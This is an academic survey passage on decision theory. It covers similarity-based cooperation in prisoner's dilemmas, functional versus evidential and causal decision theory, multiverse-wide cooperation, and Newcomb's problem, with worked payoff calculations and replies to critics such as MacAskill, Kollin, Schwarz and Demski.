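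Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) measure similarity in another way. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, they tested how language models play when told how similar their partner is, and a later section covers those experiments. They also built a model of the reasoning they observed, in which *b* is the chance that the partner would change its choice along with the agent if she changed hers. Otherwise, the partner does whatever it was going to do anyway.

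Suppose that both players in a symmetric game are set to play a strategy *s*, and one of them considers switching to *s′*. She expects her partner to switch too with probability *b* and to stay at *s* with probability 1 − *b*. The pair of strategies is a *b*-similarity equilibrium if no such switch would raise her payoff:

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s) for every alternative s′

The first entry in each bracket is her own strategy and the second is her partner's. When *b* is 0, her partner's strategy never changes with hers, and the definition reduces to the Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, she compares only outcomes in which both do the same thing, so exact copies must choose the best of those.

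In the game with payoffs of 1, 0, 2 and −1, if both players are set to defect, each gets 0. A player who switches to cooperating gets 1 with probability *b* and −1 otherwise, an average of 2*b* − 1, so switching is better if *b* is above one half. If both are set to cooperate, each gets 1. A player who switches to defecting gets 0 with probability *b* and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 − 2*b*, so switching is worse if *b* is above one half. Above one half, then, the players can settle on mutual cooperation but not on mutual defection. Kundu and colleagues use payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, each 1 higher than those here, and get the same threshold.

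The threshold is 0.75 for *r* but one half for *b* because *r* includes matches that happen by luck, while *b* is the amount by which the agent's cooperating raises the probability that her partner cooperates. A partner who ignores her and tosses a coin still matches her half the time, so *r* is one half although *b* is 0. A partner who makes the same move as her in half the games and tosses a coin in the rest matches her in three games out of four, so *r* is 0.75 and *b* is one half. For partners like these, *b* equals 2*r* − 1. She should cooperate if *b*, multiplied by what she gains from the partner's cooperation, exceeds what she loses by cooperating.

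| Both cooperate / both defect / lone defector / lone cooperator | Cost of cooperating | Worth of the partner's cooperation | Threshold for *r* | Threshold for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 / 1,000 / 1,001,000 / 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| 1 / 0 / 2 / −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

In the previous section, 0.001 was also the probability of facing a copy above which an FDT agent should cooperate. The figures match because the choice of a stranger who is not a copy does not vary with the agent's.

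How often two players agree is a poor guide to *b*. Two unrelated players who each defect 97.5 per cent of the time will agree in about 95 per cent of their games, yet neither has any reason to cooperate with the other. Estimating *b* requires knowing how the partner's choice would vary with the agent's, which takes some understanding of how each of them decides.

Larger groups have the same threshold in some games. In Kundu and colleagues' three-player public goods game, each unit that a player contributes grows by half, and all three share the result equally. A contributor therefore loses half a unit and gives half a unit to each of the others. If nobody was going to contribute, a player who decides to contribute changes her expected payoff by *b* − 0.5, so the threshold is again one half. But as the group grows, it becomes less likely that everybody moves together. With ten players and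 a *b* of 0.9, all nine others move with her only about 39 per cent of the time. This weakens the guarantee that Kundu and colleagues prove about the quality of equilibria.

Some games have a *b*-similarity equilibrium only when *b* is 0 or 1. One example is a version of rock, paper, scissors in which a win scores 2, a loss scores −2 and a tie scores 1. If both players are set to play rock, either can expect more than 1 by switching to paper, because the partner might stay with rock. If both choose at random, either does better by settling on one move, because the partner might make the same change, and they would then be certain to tie.

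Kundu and colleagues present the concept as a description of behaviour and doubt that they can settle whether an ideally rational agent would follow it. They say that following it seems to require some EDT-style reasoning, and that a causal decision theorist who considers the similarity mere correlation will defect at any value of *b*.

Near the threshold, it matters a good deal whether the partner models the agent accurately. Suppose *b* is really 0.6 in the second game, but the partner thinks it is 0.4 and so intends to defect. The agent's best response is to defect too, which gives her 0. If she could show the partner how she decides, both would cooperate and she would get 1, so the demonstration is worth up to 1 to her. A swindler who only pretended to reason like the partner would gain 2 from it, so the partner has good reason to ignore any evidence that is easy to fake.

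### Beliefs about oneself as evidence about others

The similarity model takes *b* as given. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains how an agent could arrive at such a connection from her own beliefs. Its agents form beliefs about whole universes that contain them, whereas agents in the usual theory of reinforcement learning form beliefs about an environment that does not include them. The paper's agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and are uncertain about themselves in the same way as they are about other people.

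This links an agent's beliefs about her own policy to her beliefs about others'. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she and her partner run the same program, and a 40 per cent chance that their programs are unrelated. She does not yet know what her program will do, and considers cooperation and defection equally likely for each program. If she supposes she cooperates, the probability that her partner does too is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. If she supposes she defects, the probability that her partner cooperates is 0.2. Let the payoffs be 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Cooperating then has an expected value of 0.6 and defecting 0.4, so she cooperates.

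Meulemans and colleagues write that agents may resemble each other because they have a common origin, as AIs built on the same base model or animals with the same genes do, or because they separately arrived at the same solution to a problem. An agent who considers both possibilities will treat her own decision to cooperate as evidence that similar agents decide likewise, even if nobody has shown her the partner's code or given her a similarity score.

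Meulemans and colleagues call the resulting pattern of play an embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best given the true similarities between agents. In the subjective version, each agent's policy is best given what that agent believes about those similarities. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach the subjective version, provided that each initially gives some probability to the universe it is actually in.

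They also argue that the links are not an arbitrary assumption. An agent who follows Occam's razor assigns higher prior probability to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because most of the first agent's description can be reused for the second. So an agent with this prior always starts out believing that her policy carries some information about her surroundings, including any other agents.

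This is a good reason to expect some correlation, but the theorem only guarantees that the shared information is more than zero, and cooperation in the second game requires *b* to be above one half. The correlation also doesn't settle the dispute with CDT, because a causal decision theorist can accept it and still defect. Meulemans and colleagues take the evidential side, and their agents evaluate a policy by what it would be evidence for.

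### Would two realistic FDT agents cooperate?

An FDT agent takes into account everything that depends on the output of her decision function. This may not include the choice of a partner who merely resembles her. Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues that on the usual reading it does not.

Kollin compares two ways of evaluating an output. Yudkowsky and Soares use the causal-style version, in which the agent applies the *do* operator to the node for her function. In the conditional version, she asks how likely each outcome is given that her function returns that output, much as an EDT agent conditions on her acts. Kollin presents the argument in terms of UDT and says it also applies to FDT and TDT.

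If two agents follow the ideal theory perfectly, they share a node and cooperate under either version. Real agents have limited time and computing power, so they would have to approximate the ideal, for example by sampling a few possible outcomes or using rules of thumb, and no two would do it in quite the same way. Two such agents would therefore run different functions, so the graph needs a node for each, with an arrow from the ideal theory to both.

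An agent using the causal-style version sets her own node to "cooperate" and deletes the arrow leading to it from the ideal theory. Her partner's node isn't downstream of hers, so the probability that the partner cooperates stays the same, and she defects. Her partner reasons the same way and also defects. The same step leads an FDT agent to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, where the lesion plays the role of the ideal theory.

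Under the conditional version, her output is evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and so about what her partner will do. Suppose each approximation agrees with the ideal 90 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and she initially thinks the ideal is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting. The two approximations then match 82 per cent of the time, because both are right in 81 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 1 per cent. That is above the threshold of 0.75, so she cooperates even with the less generous payoffs.

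Much depends on her not knowing what the ideal theory recommends. If she were certain that it recommended cooperation, she would expect her partner to cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever she did, and she would learn from her own output only whether she had made a mistake. The conditional version would then recommend defecting too. Kollin does require that nothing screen off the correlation in this way, but this condition is hard to meet for agents who have already thought about the prisoner's dilemma.

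One might reply that the two agents could happen to use the same approximation. Kollin thinks this is far too unlikely, since there may be infinitely many approximations and the slightest difference creates a second node. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, a chance of more than one in a thousand would be enough to favour cooperation, so the reply has some force when cooperating means giving up little. It has very little force in the game where the chance must exceed one half.

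Another reply is that the agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems, including this one, and approximate it only in harder ones. Kollin answers that they would then have to classify exactly the same problems as simple. That follows only because Kollin takes a node to represent a procedure's responses to every possible problem. In FDT, the node represents the output for one set of beliefs and one graph. Two people can use the same short calculation in the prisoner's dilemma even if they choose mortgages in quite different ways, and FDT does not obviously require separate nodes for their answers.

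A third suggestion is for each agent to act as if she were the ideal theory, since her partner's approximation depends on it. Kollin thinks this also fails. An agent who imagines that she is the ideal theory expects her partner to imagine the same thing and therefore cooperate. She concludes that she can safely defect, and her partner concludes the same.

Levinstein and Soares wrote that the twin runs the agent's algorithm or a close approximation of it. Their explanation in *Cheating Death in Damascus* is that the agent controls her own algorithm, and therefore her twin's, "because those are the same algorithm". This works for an exact copy, but Kollin found no explanation of why a close approximation would be enough.

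A commenter on the essay thought it took the rules for drawing nodes too seriously. On this view, a node is a practical device for predicting what follows from a decision, and different agents may draw their graphs differently. Two similar agents could then share a node, but they would have no rule for deciding when they are similar enough.

Moving to the conditional version also has a drawback. If the lesion in the smoking lesion problem makes an agent's decision procedure more likely to return "smoke", the conditional version seems to recommend refraining, as EDT does, which FDT was supposed to avoid. Kollin is not worried by this, because the tickle defence covers many such cases. Kollin also mentions Troll Bridge, a problem that people usually count in favour of the causal-style version. Kollin concludes only that someone who wants her theory to cooperate reliably with similar opponents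 has a reason to prefer the conditional version.

### Partners who want different things

Even two flawless reasoners may not share a function if they have different goals. FDT takes an agent's beliefs and her graph as inputs, and the graph includes her payoffs. If one player wants money for a hospital and the other wants it for a yacht, their inputs differ, so their choices are two separate mathematical facts. FDT has no rule for deciding whether the second choice would change if the first did.

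In a symmetric game the difference may be superficial. Both players can turn their goals into the same table of payoffs, and they may use the same procedure to choose a move from it. The hospital and the yacht play no part in that step. An agent can sometimes prove that her partner will reason as she does. Suppose she sits in a red room and her otherwise identical partner sits in a blue one. If swapping "red" and "blue" throughout her reasoning produces equally valid reasoning for her partner, she can infer that both will reach the same conclusion.

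Asymmetric games are harder. Kollin suggests that an agent could choose a policy for both sides of the game, such as "cooperate as player 1 and cooperate as player 2", without considering which side she is on. This makes the choice symmetric again, but it requires her to give weight to payoffs she would have received on the side she knows she isn't on, and a selfish agent may not see why she should.

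The policy must also specify how to trade one side's gains against the other's when there are several ways to cooperate. The players' utilities alone don't determine this, because multiplying all of one player's utilities by ten leaves her preferences unchanged but gives them ten times the weight in a simple sum. But in the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection however their utilities are scaled.

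### When do two systems run the same algorithm?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill raises a more basic objection, that there is no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that prints a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign machine calculates the negative of each answer, so the two run different algorithms. If foreigners use the sign for positive numbers, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. Each machine is physically the same in both cases, so whether they run the same algorithm depends on how people interpret the display.

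MacAskill thinks the same difficulty affects any account of when two algorithms are similar. Such an account may also produce too many matches. Most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from a system's physical states to the states of a program, and a complicated system allows many such mappings. If part of the American economy matched an FDT agent's algorithm under one of them, she would have to suppose that the economy would change with her decision.

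In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir hold that it is often indeterminate which function a system computes. They argue that philosophers have conflated two problems under the name "computational indeterminacy", one of which is how to group a system's physical states and match them to abstract ones.

The calculator example by itself is a weak objection to FDT. As a reader replied to MacAskill, the two machines are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed translation turns the outputs of one into the outputs of the other. Someone who knows what one calculator displays can therefore work out what the other will display, even if their users read the minus sign differently. Similarly, an agent does not need her partner to use the same notation. If the partner writes "D" to cooperate, she can look at how its move affects the payoffs and translate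 accordingly.

The accidental match with the economy is harder to rule out. An obvious proposal counts a mapping only if the agent could use it to learn about the other system from her own output. That would exclude contrived mappings, which nobody could construct without already knowing what the economy was going to do. But it defines dependence by what her output is evidence for, which leads back to the conditional version of the theory.

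Abram Demski, a researcher who works on theories like FDT, replied to a draft of the critique. He accepts that the indeterminacy is a serious challenge and that a good account of computation must not imply that every physical system runs every algorithm. But he thinks anyone who believes that minds are computations also needs such an account, to say which physical systems carry them out. Demski adds that Bayesians already treat the probabilities in a decision problem as partly subjective, and an agent's judgements about what would follow from her output could be subjective too. This would allow FDT to guide a particular agent, but two FDT agents who judged their similarity differently could still fail to cooperate without either making a mistake.

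### Supposing the impossible

To follow FDT, an agent has to suppose that her algorithm returns something it does not return, even if she knows that her partner runs the same algorithm. Schwarz raises three worries about this in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

He starts from the way mathematicians reason from false suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept that anything derivable from the supposition would be true if the supposition were. But everything is derivable from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends cooperating, then by this reasoning, had it recommended defecting, the other player would have both defected and cooperated, and any other impossibility would have been true as well.

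His second worry is that the supposition makes an agent's probabilities incoherent. She presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that her function returns what it actually returns. She therefore rejects something that follows from statements she is certain of, which breaks the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt Joyce's theorem about preferences and expected utility to FDT, but Schwarz doubts it because the theorem assumes that suppositions leave an agent's probabilities coherent.

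Schwarz's third worry applies to partners who are not copies. To evaluate an act, an FDT agent supposes that FDT recommends it for her kind of problem, at every place and time. Say FDT recommends one act for problem P and another for a slightly different problem P′. It is unclear whether she may keep the answer to P′ fixed when she supposes a different answer to P. If she may not, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. If she may, her supposition will not change the act of a partner who has slightly different payoffs and so faces P′.

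Published FDT has a partial answer to the first worry. An agent sets one node and follows the arrows out of it, rather than deriving everything that follows from the false statement, so she never reaches the contradiction. This prevents the explosion, but somebody still has to decide which arrows to draw in the graph. MacAskill suspects that no natural method would draw the right ones. When he imagines the nearest world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, it has radically different laws of nature and contains nothing of value.

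In his reply to MacAskill, Demski addresses the second worry by pointing to logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. It does not require an agent to be certain of everything her beliefs entail. Demski concedes that the method falls short of what FDT needs, since it had so far yielded only a conditional closer in spirit to EDT. He also mentions a simplified decision theory based on the logic of provability, in which a deterministic agent uses what it can prove to work out which outcomes are possible. Such models suggest that the idea can be made precise in restricted settings.

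Defenders of FDT often say that CDT has the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a CDT agent imagines her physical act changing while her decision function stays the same, which is impossible if the function controls the act. Schwarz answers that when a causal decision theorist considers cooperating, she imagines a world in which her decision function also tells her to cooperate. Demski argued that if physics is mathematics, even suppositions about physical events concern mathematical falsehoods. Demski withdrew the argument after a reader objected that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed.

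Schwarz also asks why FDT needs impossible suppositions. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who cooperates in problems like this one. Such agents exist, whether or not they follow FDT, so the supposition isn't impossible. But it is only about her, and to infer her partner's choice she would again need to know how the two are connected.

These exchanges favour the conditional version when the partner is only similar. It does not require deciding whether two systems run the same algorithm, and it allows for degrees of resemblance. However, it makes FDT much harder to distinguish from EDT, apart from the fact that FDT does not condition on observations.

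### Agents one can never observe

The most ambitious use of similarity is Oesterheld's proposal, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), to cooperate with agents too far away to exchange any signal with us. The paper begins with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, saying that they all think alike about strange problems. Each can reply "C" (cooperate), which gives every other player $2, or "D" (defect), which gives the sender $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates but only $5 if everyone defects. By the reasoning above, a player should cooperate if doing so raises the probability that each other player cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

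Oesterheld then adds an assumption from physics, that the universe is vast, or one of many, and contains a great many intelligent beings. Some of them presumably think about such problems as we do but want different things. He imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it further, which is worth 1 to her, or do something worth 100 to distant agents with other values, such as founding a society that produces interesting art. Elsewhere, an agent who cares only about art has all the art she wants and could easily relieve a lot of suffering. If both help, both do much better by their own values. Neither will ever learn what the other did, but they don't need to check on each other, just as two copies in separate rooms don't.

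An agent may help others who can do nothing for her, because her choice is linked to the choices of a third group who can help her. Oesterheld concludes that everyone involved should pursue the same weighted sum of all the participants' values. He acknowledges that comparing utilities between agents is difficult, a problem of scale that also arises in asymmetric games.

All this gives an agent a reason to study what distant agents value. She cannot observe them, but Oesterheld thinks the evolution of minds and cultures provides at least weak evidence about their values, and he discusses how to act under the uncertainty that remains. Knowing their values better makes her help more useful to them. She benefits indirectly, because her decision to study their values is evidence that they are studying values like hers. She would gain if they had an accurate model of agents like her, although she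 cannot show them what she is like.

An agent who cooperates because her choice is correlated with her partners' choices could lose her reason to cooperate if she learns too much about what they will choose. Oesterheld notes that people on Earth usually have other evidence about one another's behaviour, which makes the evidence from their own choices less important. He therefore expects this kind of reasoning to have few implications for how they deal with one another.

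A causal decision theorist will generally see no reason to take part, and Kollin's argument suggests that an FDT agent using the causal-style version would seldom see one either. Even an agent who accepts the evidential reasoning faces a difficulty, because the proposal needs other agents who decide as she does but want something different. If her choice is connected only with those of near-copies, they will mostly share her values already, and there is nothing to trade. Oesterheld argues that the decision whether to cooperate can be linked even across agents with different values.

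We can use his example to work out how strong the link has to be. Suppose there are equal numbers of suffering reducers and art lovers, and she cares about what happens everywhere. If she decides to help, a share *c* of the suffering reducers also decide to help, and each gives up 1 by her standards. A share *d* of the art lovers also decide to help, and each provides 100. Helping is worthwhile only if *d* is more than a hundredth of *c*. The number of agents cancels out, so a larger universe does not make up for a weak link to agents with other values. Some distant agents might also be disposed to do the opposite of what she does, which would count against helping.

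Another objection is that some of the distant agents may not care about events in our part of the universe, in which case nothing we do here can help them. Others may have values that directly conflict with hers, so whatever helps them harms her. And if the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many agents of every kind, with infinite amounts of suffering and art whatever she does. There is no agreed way to compare such totals.

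Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), whose predecessor supported some of the early work, keeps a list of papers on it that runs to 2025. But according to CLR's *Overview*, the subject is not currently one of its research priorities.

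## Newcomb's problem and what counts as a prediction of oneself

Newcomb's problem replaces the copy with a predictor. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and causal and evidential decision theorists have argued about it ever since. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains 1,000 dollars. Box B is opaque and contains either a million dollars or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already forecast her choice and left. He put the million in box B if he expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

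### What each theory makes of the boxes

An EDT agent values each choice by the payoff she would expect if she learned she had made it. If she learned she had taken only box B, she would expect it to be full with probability 0.99, so she values that choice at 990,000. If she learned she had taken both boxes, that probability would be 0.01, which gives a value of 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000, or 11,000, so she takes only box B.

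A CDT agent assigns some probability *p* to box B being full and uses the same *p* for either choice, because nothing she does now can change what is in the box. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever *p* is. As in the twin dilemma, thinking harder only persuades her that *p* is low.

An FDT agent reaches the same two figures as the EDT agent but calculates them differently. In her graph, arrows run from her decision function to both her act and the prediction. The probability that box B is full is 0.99 when she sets the function's output to "one box" and 0.01 when she sets it to "both".

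Yudkowsky and Soares answer a common objection to one-boxing. Once the FDT agent has finished reasoning, she is almost certain that she will take one box, and therefore 99 per cent sure that the million is there, so the objection is that she should now take the extra 1,000 as well. She doesn't think her choice sends a signal into the past, but to evaluate taking both boxes, she has to suppose that her function returned "both", and in that case the predictor would probably have foreseen it.

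A causal decision theorist says that if she took only box B, she would get whatever is already in it. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this is the natural reading of the English sentence. He grants that when the predictor is very reliable, we can also read it as supposing a different choice and then revising the earlier events to fit. He advises defenders of FDT to drop their claims about such sentences and say directly that they are supposing a different output. This is good advice, since the meaning of "if she took one box" cannot determine which supposition ought to guide her.

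### How accurate the predictor has to be

Taking one box can be better even if the predictor is far less than 99 per cent accurate. Let *x* be the probability that he is right about the agent if she takes one box, and *y* the probability that he is right if she takes both. The expected value of taking one box is 1,000,000*x*, and that of taking both is 1,000,000(1 − *y*) + 1,000. Taking one box is therefore better when *x* + *y* is above 1.001, or when the average of *x* and *y* is above 0.5005.

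*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gives the general condition that the average must exceed (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. Raising the sum in box A to 500,000 would raise the threshold to 0.75.

The predictor's overall success rate is a poor guide to this average, just as frequent agreement was in the case of a similar partner. If 95 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always forecasts "both" will be right 95 per cent of the time, but the average of *x* and *y* will be only one half.

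### Two Newcomb problems side by side

The threshold of 0.5005 also appeared in the prisoner's dilemma with a similar partner, and Lewis explains why. In his version of the dilemma, each of two prisoners can take 1,000 dollars or leave it, and each also receives a million if and only if the other leaves the 1,000. These are the same payoffs as in the twin dilemma. Each prisoner chooses whether to take a sure thousand, while something she cannot influence determines whether she gets a million.

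The only apparent difference from the prisoner's dilemma is that in Newcomb's problem the million depends on a prediction. Lewis argues that the prediction does not have to come before the agent's choice, so long as she cannot affect it. Nobody has to believe anything about her choice either, because a machine could run the predictive process and release the money automatically. One way to predict her choice would be to put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and see what it does. The replica could be flesh and blood, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament. She may be a poor replica, but her reliability only has to exceed 0.5005. The other prisoner can therefore serve as the predictor, and the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each player.

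Yudkowsky and Soares use the same equivalence to explain why FDT recommends taking only one box. Their predictor has an accurate representation of the agent's decision function, in his head, in his notes or on a computer, although he does not choose as she does. In effect, that representation is her twin, and she cooperates with it for the same reason she would cooperate with an actual twin.

Lewis drew the opposite conclusion. He defended taking both boxes however reliable the predictor was, and defecting however alike the two prisoners were. His argument that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem favours neither side. It does challenge anyone who would cooperate with her copy but take both boxes. It also makes Newcomb's problem harder to dismiss as fantasy. Some people refused to trust intuitions about what Lewis called "goofball cases", and he replied that prisoner's dilemmas are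 deplorably common.

*Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici 2023) discusses the objection that Lewis, in treating the two problems as one, neglected differences in what the agents know. One such difference might be that the agent facing the boxes has seen the predictor's record, whereas a prisoner has to infer her partner's choice from their resemblance. That affects how confident each should be, but once both have settled on a probability, their calculations are the same.

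An FDT agent has a different reason for caution about the equivalence. For Lewis, any process that is reliable enough creates a Newcomb problem, regardless of why it is reliable, but an FDT agent's choice depends on why the process is reliable.

### Why the smoking lesion is different

The smoking lesion problem shows what depends on the reason. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper noticed that it has the same probabilities and payoffs as Newcomb's problem under different names. The lesion corresponds to a disposition to take both boxes, smoking to taking both, and dying of cancer to finding box B empty. That is why the figures of 990,000 and 11,000 appear in both. CDT therefore goes with smoking and taking both boxes, and EDT with refraining and taking one, unless the tickle defence applies. (If it does, the same kind of self-knowledge may lead an EDT agent to take both boxes as well,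 since her act then tells her nothing new about how the predictor sees her.)

Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent could not consistently take one box and smoke. FDT recommends doing both, because the predictor made his forecast by working out what the agent's reasoning would produce, whereas no such process causes the cancer.

One argument for treating the problems differently is that a CDT agent would bind herself in advance in one but not the other. If she could commit to taking one box before the predictor studies her, her expected payoff would rise from $11,000 to $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to do it. She would refuse to commit to not smoking, even before any cancer develops, because she would lose the pleasure of smoking without reducing her risk. Yudkowsky and Soares, who take the argument from Yudkowsky's earlier work, infer that the two problems must differ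 in some way that matters to a decision.

Under CDT, binding oneself early differs from choosing one box later because only the early binding causes the predictor to fill the box. The open question is whether an agent who never bound herself should act as if she had. Schwarz describes a series of steps that leads from early binding to the family of theories that includes FDT. The first is a suggestion by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that we should all bind ourselves to one-boxing now, even if we never expect to meet a predictor. One might then extend this to blindly making whatever choices successful agents make in every kind of problem, and finally to making those choices deliberately, because successful agents are disposed to make them. A causal decision theorist can accept the first step and reject the last, because in the last step the agent judges a present act by the merits of a disposition.

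### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

People who take one box usually leave with $1 million, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers by asking why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that "the riches were reserved for the irrational", because there was no million for the two-boxers to take when they made their choice.

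Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* offers a newer causalist reply. It is a dialogue in which a two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth an agent creates in the long run, rather than the wealth she ends up with. On the causalist view, the one-boxer's choice did not create her million, because the money was already in the box.

Lewis considered whether one-boxers could at least agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, and concluded that they need not. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. For people who believe him, making that choice is strong evidence that they will get the million, so EDT recommends it. The choice would then be both rational and irrational by EDT's standard, which is impossible. Evidential decision theorists can therefore deny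 that irrational choices ever foreseeably make people rich, while causal decision theorists can still say that they do. Lewis called this a standoff. A similar argument works for FDT if the predictor models the agent, because the output of her decision function then determines the reward she expects, and she takes that into account.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality begs the question. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make people who follow this theory rich, but nobody would be impressed, because the theory gives terrible advice nearly everywhere else. Causal decision theorists could dismiss EDT's success in Newcomb's problem in the same way, by pointing to its advice against smoking. They cannot use that argument against FDT, which recommends smoking.

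It also doesn't matter which decision theory the agent follows. Someone who always leaves transparent boxes alone out of superstition will get the million too, as long as the predictor can tell. The problem is fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense because the payoff depends only on what the agent does in it.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out a difficulty with this notion of fairness. If somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, the FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent may escape. The punishment depends only on acts, yet the game seems unfair to the FDT agent. It would be fairer to compare her result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of a CDT agent, but they know of no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

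In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says he thinks it is weak to claim success in a class of problems that nobody can define, and that each theory already does best by its own reading of expected utility. He also answers the argument that a daughter's parents would be glad to hear that she follows FDT. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, and her parents didn't know whether she had it, they would hope to hear that she follows EDT. The example is effective because what parents would be glad to hear is an evidential test, and in the lesion problem that test favours EDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

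Demski replies that problems can be written as single-player game trees, with moves by the agent and by chance and a payoff at the end of each branch. Such a tree has no way to specify the agent's decision theory, so it cannot represent an unfair problem. However, whoever draws the tree has to decide how to represent the predictor. If the predictor simulates the agent, a defender of FDT will draw the forecast as an earlier move by the agent, which she cannot tell apart from her later one. A causal decision theorist will draw the forecast as already settled when the agent chooses.

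The same ambiguity affects the informal definition. In the causal sense, the million does not depend on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma. Newcomb's problem counts as fair only if "depends" includes subjunctive dependence, which a causal decision theorist has no reason to accept as a guide to choice. Fairness can still exclude a mind reader who pays agents just for following one theory. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends the idea of fairness with symmetry arguments, and adds that critics would never hold any other way of making decisions to such a standard. One natural symmetry argument is that for every predictor who pays only CDT agents we can imagine another who pays only FDT agents, so neither is a reason to prefer one theory, though this does not show that one-boxing is right.

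### A predictor who goes by nationality

A predictor can be accurate without modelling anyone's reasoning. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. The predictor might instead know how the agent behaved in the past, or paint box A in her favourite colour, knowing she will struggle to leave it. None of these methods involves running her algorithm. MacAskill concludes that FDT would treat most possible predictors as it treats the lesion and recommend taking both boxes, even though the appeal of one-boxing motivated the theory.

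To put numbers on this, suppose there are as many Scots as English, that 90 per cent of Scots and 10 per cent of the English take one box, and that the predictor fills box B for every Scot. He is right 90 per cent of the time. The values of the two choices then depend on the theory and on whether the agent knows her own nationality:

| Predictor and agent | Theory | Only box B | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
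| Models her reasoning, 99% accurate | EDT, FDT | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Uses nationality, which she does not know | EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| Uses nationality, which she does not know | CDT, FDT | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Uses nationality, and she knows she is Scottish | all three | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |

The last row weakens the example. Most people know where they come from, and a Scot who knows that the predictor fills the box for all Scots learns nothing about its contents from her choice, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes. The theories disagree only if she doesn't know her label, as she might not know whether she has a gene. The case is then similar enough to the smoking lesion that a defender of FDT can recommend both boxes. Demski suggests separating evidential Newcomb problems from functional ones, and doubts that one-boxing is attractive when the predictor's methods are so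 crude.

FDT's supporters can no longer treat greater average wealth as decisive if they accept this. With a hidden label, one-boxers in this population average 900,000 and two-boxers 101,000, so an EDT agent can ask the FDT agent why she isn't rich. The FDT agent has to answer that the riches were reserved for Scots and that she had no say in whether she was one. This answer is sound, but it differs from Lewis's only in the group it names. Before appealing to average wealth, FDT's supporters have to show that the agent's decision controls whatever the predictor is responding to.

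Even a forecast based on a label, such as being Scottish, might sometimes depend on the agent's decision. Demski imagines that one Scot in ten grew up with a certain fairy tale, and that the tale is connected with how the agent decides. If she reasoned her way to a different choice, those Scots might too, which would slightly change how Scots tend to choose. Usually this would not be enough to change the forecast. But box A holds only 1,000, compared with a possible million in the other box, so an FDT agent should take one box if she thinks there is more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that the forecast depends on her decision.

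### Where the advice changes

MacAskill's second complaint is that FDT's advice changes at an arbitrary point. If a physical process makes people inclined to take one box and also puts money in box B, FDT recommends taking both boxes. If another person instead observes the process and fills box B when the process will make the agent a one-boxer, MacAskill presumes that FDT must recommend taking one box, because somebody is now making a prediction. He finds it odd that this should matter so much.

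FDT need not imply this, because the observer still bases the forecast on a label. The process influences both the agent's choice and the forecast, but the forecast does not depend on her decision function.

In his harder example, the process becomes more complicated step by step until it amounts to a model of the agent. At some step the advice must switch. Demski answers that every theory of expected utility has such switches. If one act is worth 1 and another 0.999, a tiny change can reverse the recommendation. CDT's advice can also switch after a small change in the bias of a coin that determines what causes what.

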